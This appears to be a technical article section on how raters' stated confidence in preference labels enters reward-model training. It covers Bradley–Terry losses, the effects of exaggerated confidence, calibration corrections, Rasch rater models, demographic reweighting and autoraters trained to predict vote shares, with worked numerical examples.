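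*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) deals with raters who get their labels from a chatbot. If two raters paste the ibuprofen question into the same chatbot, their labels will predict each other perfectly, and ordinary peer prediction will give them high scores. The proposed method scores a label by the information it adds beyond an outside source, such as a chatbot's own answer. A rater who copies the chatbot adds nothing, but two raters who both noticed something the chatbot missed still get credit for agreeing.

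### Collusion and cost

Raters who copy from the same chatbot collude without planning to, but raters can also plan together. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems only for a single deceptive participant, and they say collusion needs more research. The truth serum offers some protection, because with α = 1 the scores add up to zero and the raters as a whole can't gain, but some raters can still gain while others lose. Suppose 5% of raters would normally report an error in a proof, and everyone expects 5%. If a fifth of the raters secretly agree to report one every time, the share rises to 24%. The conspirators, who can predict this exactly, score 1.25 each, while the honest raters who found no error score −0.39.

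Raters who care about the result can also lie in their predictions. In the case where the rule flipped the answer to "no", the raters who answered "yes" could have made "yes" win by predicting 80% instead of 90%. Prelec and colleagues recommend using the truth serum's payments to discourage this, but the deterrent is weak, because a rater who believes 90% expects to lose less than 0.04 points by saying 80%.

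These methods also need more raters than most projects have. Suppose 35% of raters report an error in a flawed proof and 10% report one in a sound proof. Suppose also that raters who report an error always predict that 40% of raters will do so, while the others predict 10%. The rule then rejects a proof whenever more than 14.3% of raters report an error, so with five raters a single report is enough. It would catch 88% of the flawed proofs, compared with 24% for a majority vote, but it would also reject 41% of the sound ones. That figure would fall to 18% with 30 raters and 7% with 100.

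Predicting other people's answers takes raters extra time. In the trivia test, people spent an average of 17 seconds on each item to answer it, state their confidence and predict others' answers. If the prediction took a third of that time, adding it to 100,000 labels would take about 160 hours. That is a large increase when raters are sorting short comments, but negligible when they spend half an hour reading each proof.

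## Using stated confidence in training, and correcting it afterwards

Many developers have already collected their labels, which are choices between two answers, often with a note of how sure the rater was. They can no longer pay those raters for honesty or ask them for forecasts, but they can still try to correct the stated confidence before deciding how much it counts in training.

### From choices to scores

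A reward model scores outputs, so a developer needs a rule that connects scores to raters' choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives, each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater chooses B over A is

P(B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five points to both changes nothing. Solving for the gap gives

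r(B) − r(A) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Probability of choosing B | 50% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in scores | 0 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Training minimises the sum, over all choices, of the loss −ln σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Most pairs have only a few labels, so the reward model learns from what many pairs have in common. If answers with bold type beat otherwise similar plain ones 65% of the time, the model can learn to give bold type 0.62 extra points, even if no rater states her confidence.

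### Soft labels, weights and margins

Stated confidence can enter the loss in three ways. Let d be the gap r(B) − r(A), and suppose that a rater chose B.

soft label: −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

weight: −w ln σ(d)

margin: −ln σ(d − m)

A soft label counts a choice of B made with 70% confidence as 0.7 of a vote for B and 0.3 of a vote for A. The loss is smallest when the model also gives B a 70% chance. Some developers assign percentages to phrases instead of asking raters for them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that assigns 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% to four strengths of preference. A rater who exaggerates by one level, from 75% to 85%, adds 0.64 to the target gap between the two outputs' reward scores.

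Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with a margin, m, which in one version fell from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". With a large margin, the model had to score the preferred response well above the other before the loss became small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares this with multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the rater's preference. If the rater reported the strongest preference and the model already scores the preferred response three points higher, the weighted loss is only 0.15, but the margin loss is 0.69, the same as the plain loss when the model scores both responses equally. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that such a high loss can push a model away from predictions it already had right.

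These formulas respond differently to exaggeration. Suppose 65% of a large group of raters choose B and 35% choose A. The table shows the gap that minimises each loss. Low confidence means a soft label of 70%, a weight of 1 or a margin of 1, and high confidence means a soft label of 90%, a weight of 3 or a margin of 3.

| What enters training | Everyone reports low confidence | Everyone reports high confidence | Only those who chose B report high confidence |
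|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Soft labels | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Weights | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| Margins | 1.08 | 2.85 | 2.89 |

If all raters exaggerate their confidence equally, weighting still gives the same result, because only the ratio of the weights matters within a pair. But weighting can let a confident minority override the majority. If 35% of raters chose B with a weight of 3 and the rest chose A with a weight of 1, B would score 0.48 higher than A. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 10, 3 and 1, which it confusingly calls margins. With weights of 10 against 1, a tenth of the raters can outvote the rest.

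*HelpSteer2-Preference* argues for weighting preferences by their stated strength because annotation errors are more common among slight preferences, which then get less weight. This reduces the influence of careless errors, but it increases bias towards charming answers if raters are surest about those.

Recent projects disagree on whether to train on confidence. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) trains on researchers' choices alone and uses their stated confidence, p, only in evaluation, where it weights each comparison by 2|p − 0.5|. Reporting 90% confidence instead of 70% therefore doubles a comparison's weight, from 0.4 to 0.8. *Video2World* (2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model to 243 separate judgements of AI-built interactive worlds and counts a tie as half a vote for each side.

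### What an inflated report does

Suppose a rater's evidence supports a 70% chance that B is better, but she reports 90% because she likes B. Training on her report as a soft label pushes the gap between the two outputs' scores toward ln 9 ≈ 2.20 instead of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

Later training can magnify the difference. Developers commonly train a language model to increase its reward while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds that it writes B rather than A by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a calibrated stated confidence of 70% multiplies the odds by about 5, while an inflated 90% multiplies them by 81.

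One rater's exaggeration matters little if others err in the opposite direction. Let each report be

report = calibrated probability + shared distortion + own error

If raters' individual errors are independent and typically about 15 points, averaging 100 reports reduces the typical error from this source to 15/√100 = 1.5 points. With no shared distortion, the average will be close to the correct 70%. If all the raters like B and add 20 points, the average will be just as close to 90%. Hiring more raters won't remove that shared error, but it will make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

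For errors to cancel, the developer has to average the probabilities before converting them into gaps. Reports of 50% and 90% average 70%, which converts to a gap of 0.85. Converting each report first gives gaps of 0 and 2.20, which average 1.10. Soft-label training averages the probabilities first.

Labelling more pairs doesn't remove a shared distortion either. Raters who overrate B for its bold type will overrate other answers with bold type, and a reward model can easily detect bold type. When errors correlate with a feature like this, a model trained on more data just estimates the mistaken reward for that feature more precisely.

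Afsharrad and colleagues propose letting the reward model learn what the phrases mean. Their method divides the possible gaps into seven segments, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and learns the boundaries from the labels:

P(a given phrase) = σ(upper boundary − d) − σ(lower boundary − d)

Three language models were trained on two public datasets and tested on two benchmarks. The main version of the method had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 comparisons.

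They also tested the method with every training label moved one level up or down with equal probability. The score on one benchmark was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. They report this as robustness to systematic errors, but the errors were independent and could cancel. Learned boundaries should correct for raters who exaggerate everything, since "significantly better" would come to stand for a smaller gap, but they can't correct for raters who exaggerate only when they like an answer, because the same boundaries apply to every pair.

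A correction may also need to set the boundaries between ratings separately for each rater. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven people compared AI-generated videos and used "much better", "clearly better" and "slightly better" in very different proportions, regardless of which videos they preferred.

### Fitting a calibration curve for each rater

If a developer has enough items with known answers, it can compare each rater's stated probabilities with how often she was right and correct her other reports accordingly. Unlike calibration training, this doesn't require her to change. A simple version is

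ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is her report and q the corrected probability. If she is right 70% of the time when she says 90%, and half the time when she says 50%, then a = 0 and b = 0.85/2.20 ≈ 0.39. The developer should then read her 80% as 63%.

Correcting a rater's stated confidence with a curve fitted on answer-key items assumes that those items resemble the rest. If the curve is fitted on easy drug questions, the rater's corrected confidence will still be too high on hard ones.

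Even with a good key, the curve can miss preference-driven distortion. The rater described at the start gave every answer 60% and was right 60% of the time, so her curve would change nothing, even though only 50% of the answers she liked were correct, against 70% of those she disliked. The developer has to ask which answers she liked and add a term for it:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)) − c × L

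With L = 1 for answers she liked, L = −1 for the others and b = 1, her record gives c ≈ 0.42. The developer doesn't need to know why she is wrong more often about answers she likes. The adjustment is the same whether the cause is wishful thinking or an honest but mistaken trust in long answers, provided the pattern on the key items also holds on other items.

Without a key, a developer might use agreement with other raters. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tried this on tweets about vaccines and articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, not on AI outputs. They gave more weight to the confidence of annotators who agreed more often with their peers, then used the adjusted confidence to make soft labels for training a classifier. On the tweets, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 74.5 to 75.2. On the articles, where annotators overlapped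 less, it fell from 71.1 to 70.4. Wu and colleagues point out that the method fails when poor annotators agree with each other. It would therefore give more weight to the confidence of raters who share a liking for friendly answers.

### Modelling quality, severity and preference

A statistical model can try to separate an output's quality from the habits of the people who scored it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose the *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores of summaries:

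ln [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = quality − severity of the rater − strictness of the criterion − threshold for that step

A severe rater gives lower scores to everything, and the model adjusts for this. The adjustment matters only if raters score different items. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams' creative proposals, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but every rater scored every submission, so adjusting for severity left the teams' scores unchanged. Severity also cancels out when raters choose between two answers, because it affects both equally.

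A rater's preference for certain kinds of answers doesn't cancel out, so the statistical model needs a separate term for it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech, and included terms that let each model's severity depend on which group a comment targeted. Of these 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. For raters of AI outputs, severity could instead depend on whether an answer is friendly or terse.

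The difficulty is that such a model can't detect a preference shared by all the raters. In a comparison of A and B, a rater's log-odds of choosing B are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = quality gap + her taste for friendliness × difference in friendliness

Suppose the difference in friendliness is 1 and three raters' log-odds are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1. B could be better by 0.6, with the raters' tastes at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, or A could be better by 0.9, with their tastes at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Both explanations fit the data exactly. Assuming that the average taste is zero leads to the first explanation, but only by ruling out a shared preference in advance. A developer can test that assumption with key items, or with friendly and terse versions of the same answer.

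The model can also remove real disagreement. Suppose nurses mark down chatty answers about drugs because they have seen patients misread them. The model will show that nurses are harsh on chatty answers, and if the developer subtracts this as a bias, the scores will no longer reflect the nurses' concern. Filtering out raters carries the same risk, since it flipped nearly a fifth of majority verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' test. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept, not as a problem to solve by adjusting the model. In this example, the developer would ask the nurses for their reasons before subtracting anything.

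Some researchers keep the disagreement and model it. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts annotators of racist texts into clusters with similar perspectives and gives each cluster its own scale. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) divides the Bradley–Terry gap by a number learned for each group with particular values. If that number is 2, the chance of choosing B at a gap of 2.20 falls from 90% to 75%. But the developer may have to know the groups beforehand, because *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify hidden types of annotator from choices between two answers and need rankings of at least three.

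### Weighting the pool to match the users

If the raters differ from the people who will use the system, a developer can weight each group by its share of users divided by its share of raters. Suppose 80% of raters are under 40, and 75% of them choose B, compared with 45% of the older raters. B gets 69% of the unweighted vote. If half of the users are over 40, each older rater gets a weight of 2.5 and each younger one 0.625. B's share then falls to 60%, and the reward gap roughly halves, from 0.80 to 0.41.

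Unequal weights make the result noisier, so here 100 raters provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. The correction also assumes that the older raters resemble the older users, which is doubtful if those raters are retired engineers who label data for fun. It also can't remove a distortion that older and younger raters share.

Weighting suits questions on which users' own preferences should count, but not factual questions such as whether two drugs interact. A representative sample of patients may well answer the drug question less accurately than the unweighted pool.

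### Using disagreement or speed in place of stated confidence

A developer can also ignore what raters say about their confidence and use the share who chose each answer as the soft label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, chose a similar approach because people are poor at giving numerical estimates. They asked 480 people whether blurry or ambiguous images could show each digit from 0 to 9, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the options, and averaged about six people's answers per image. Image classifiers trained on these averages were better calibrated on difficult images than those trained on the majority label from the same answers. Using the same answers for both controls for the mistakes that relabelling alone had corrected. The result may not carry over to medical answers, which are much more complex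 than digits.

A share based on few raters is imprecise. If all three raters choose B, the raw share is 100%, which implies an infinite gap. The rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), used earlier for predicting other people's choices, gives 80%, which is a gap of 1.39.

Calibrating an automated system doesn't require paying for many labels per item. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that one label per item from a randomly chosen annotator worked almost as well as the full set of labels. Majority labels worked badly because they don't show how often annotators disagree.

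Disagreement between raters is a poor substitute for their stated confidence when the disagreement could have several causes. Ten raters who are all torn between A and B will split about evenly, but so will a group in which five firmly prefer A and five firmly prefer B. A developer could use stated confidence to distinguish these cases, but loses that information by discarding it. Using disagreement in place of confidence also fails to detect a preference that nearly all raters share, as agreement filters do.

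An AI system's stated confidence also cannot stand in for human disagreement. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested six models on judging the politeness of 498 written requests. The correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of five people's scores was never stronger than 0.14.

Response times are easy to record. A quick choice may mean that the rater found it easy, so a developer could give it more weight, assuming she read both answers. Longer texts take more time whatever she thinks of them, and a careless rater is fast on everything, so the developer should compare the time taken for each choice with the same rater's usual time for texts of that length. Even then, a rater who is swayed by one answer's warm opening will choose it quickly, and the correction will give her choice more weight.

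### Training automated raters to predict the vote

Many developers now replace some of their raters with language models, called *autoraters*. These can be overconfident too. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) compared the judgements of one autorater, gpt-6-luna, with the choices of two of the paper's authors. When the model gave one answer a probability between 70% and 90% (80% on average), the authors chose that answer only 66% of the time.

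Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train autoraters to predict what share of a population would prefer each answer, rather than to pick a winner. They tried two methods, each using 50,000 labels. In the first, they trained a model to imitate the average of ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs. In the second, they trained it on 50,000 pairs with one label each and rewarded it using the quadratic scoring rule described earlier for human raters. Each label names only one winner, but over many similar pairs the model gets the most reward by predicting the true share.

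The method with more pairs worked better. For Google's Gemma-2-9B model, the average squared difference between prediction and vote was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for imitation and 0.107 for asking the untrained model to reason and state a probability. Li and colleagues credit the variety of pairs, but the two methods also trained the model differently, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A correction that needs much less computation, rescaling the untrained model's internal probabilities by one number, reached 0.084 and had a slightly lower calibration error than either method. But the trained model was more consistent, giving the same verdict when the answers swapped places in 89% of cases, compared with 80% for the rescaled model.

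In these experiments, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than people, supplied the training labels while playing randomly chosen characters. It also supplied the votes for the main test. Li and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each judged. The trained Gemma model agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. These figures measure how well the models predict a majority verdict, but the purpose of the training was to predict how people divide.

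With human labels, the method would reproduce any distortion the raters share. If 65% of them choose B because it sounds friendly, the autorater gets the highest average reward by predicting 65%. If it detected B's error about ibuprofen and reported a 20% chance that B is the better answer, its average reward would fall by (0.65 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.20, so training would push its prediction back towards 65%. A calibration test against the same raters' votes would then miss the distortion, because 65% of them do choose B.

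The autorater's prediction is still useful for learning which tone people like. To find out whether the two drugs interact, the developer has to train the autorater on a different target, such as pharmacists' verdicts on the claim itself.
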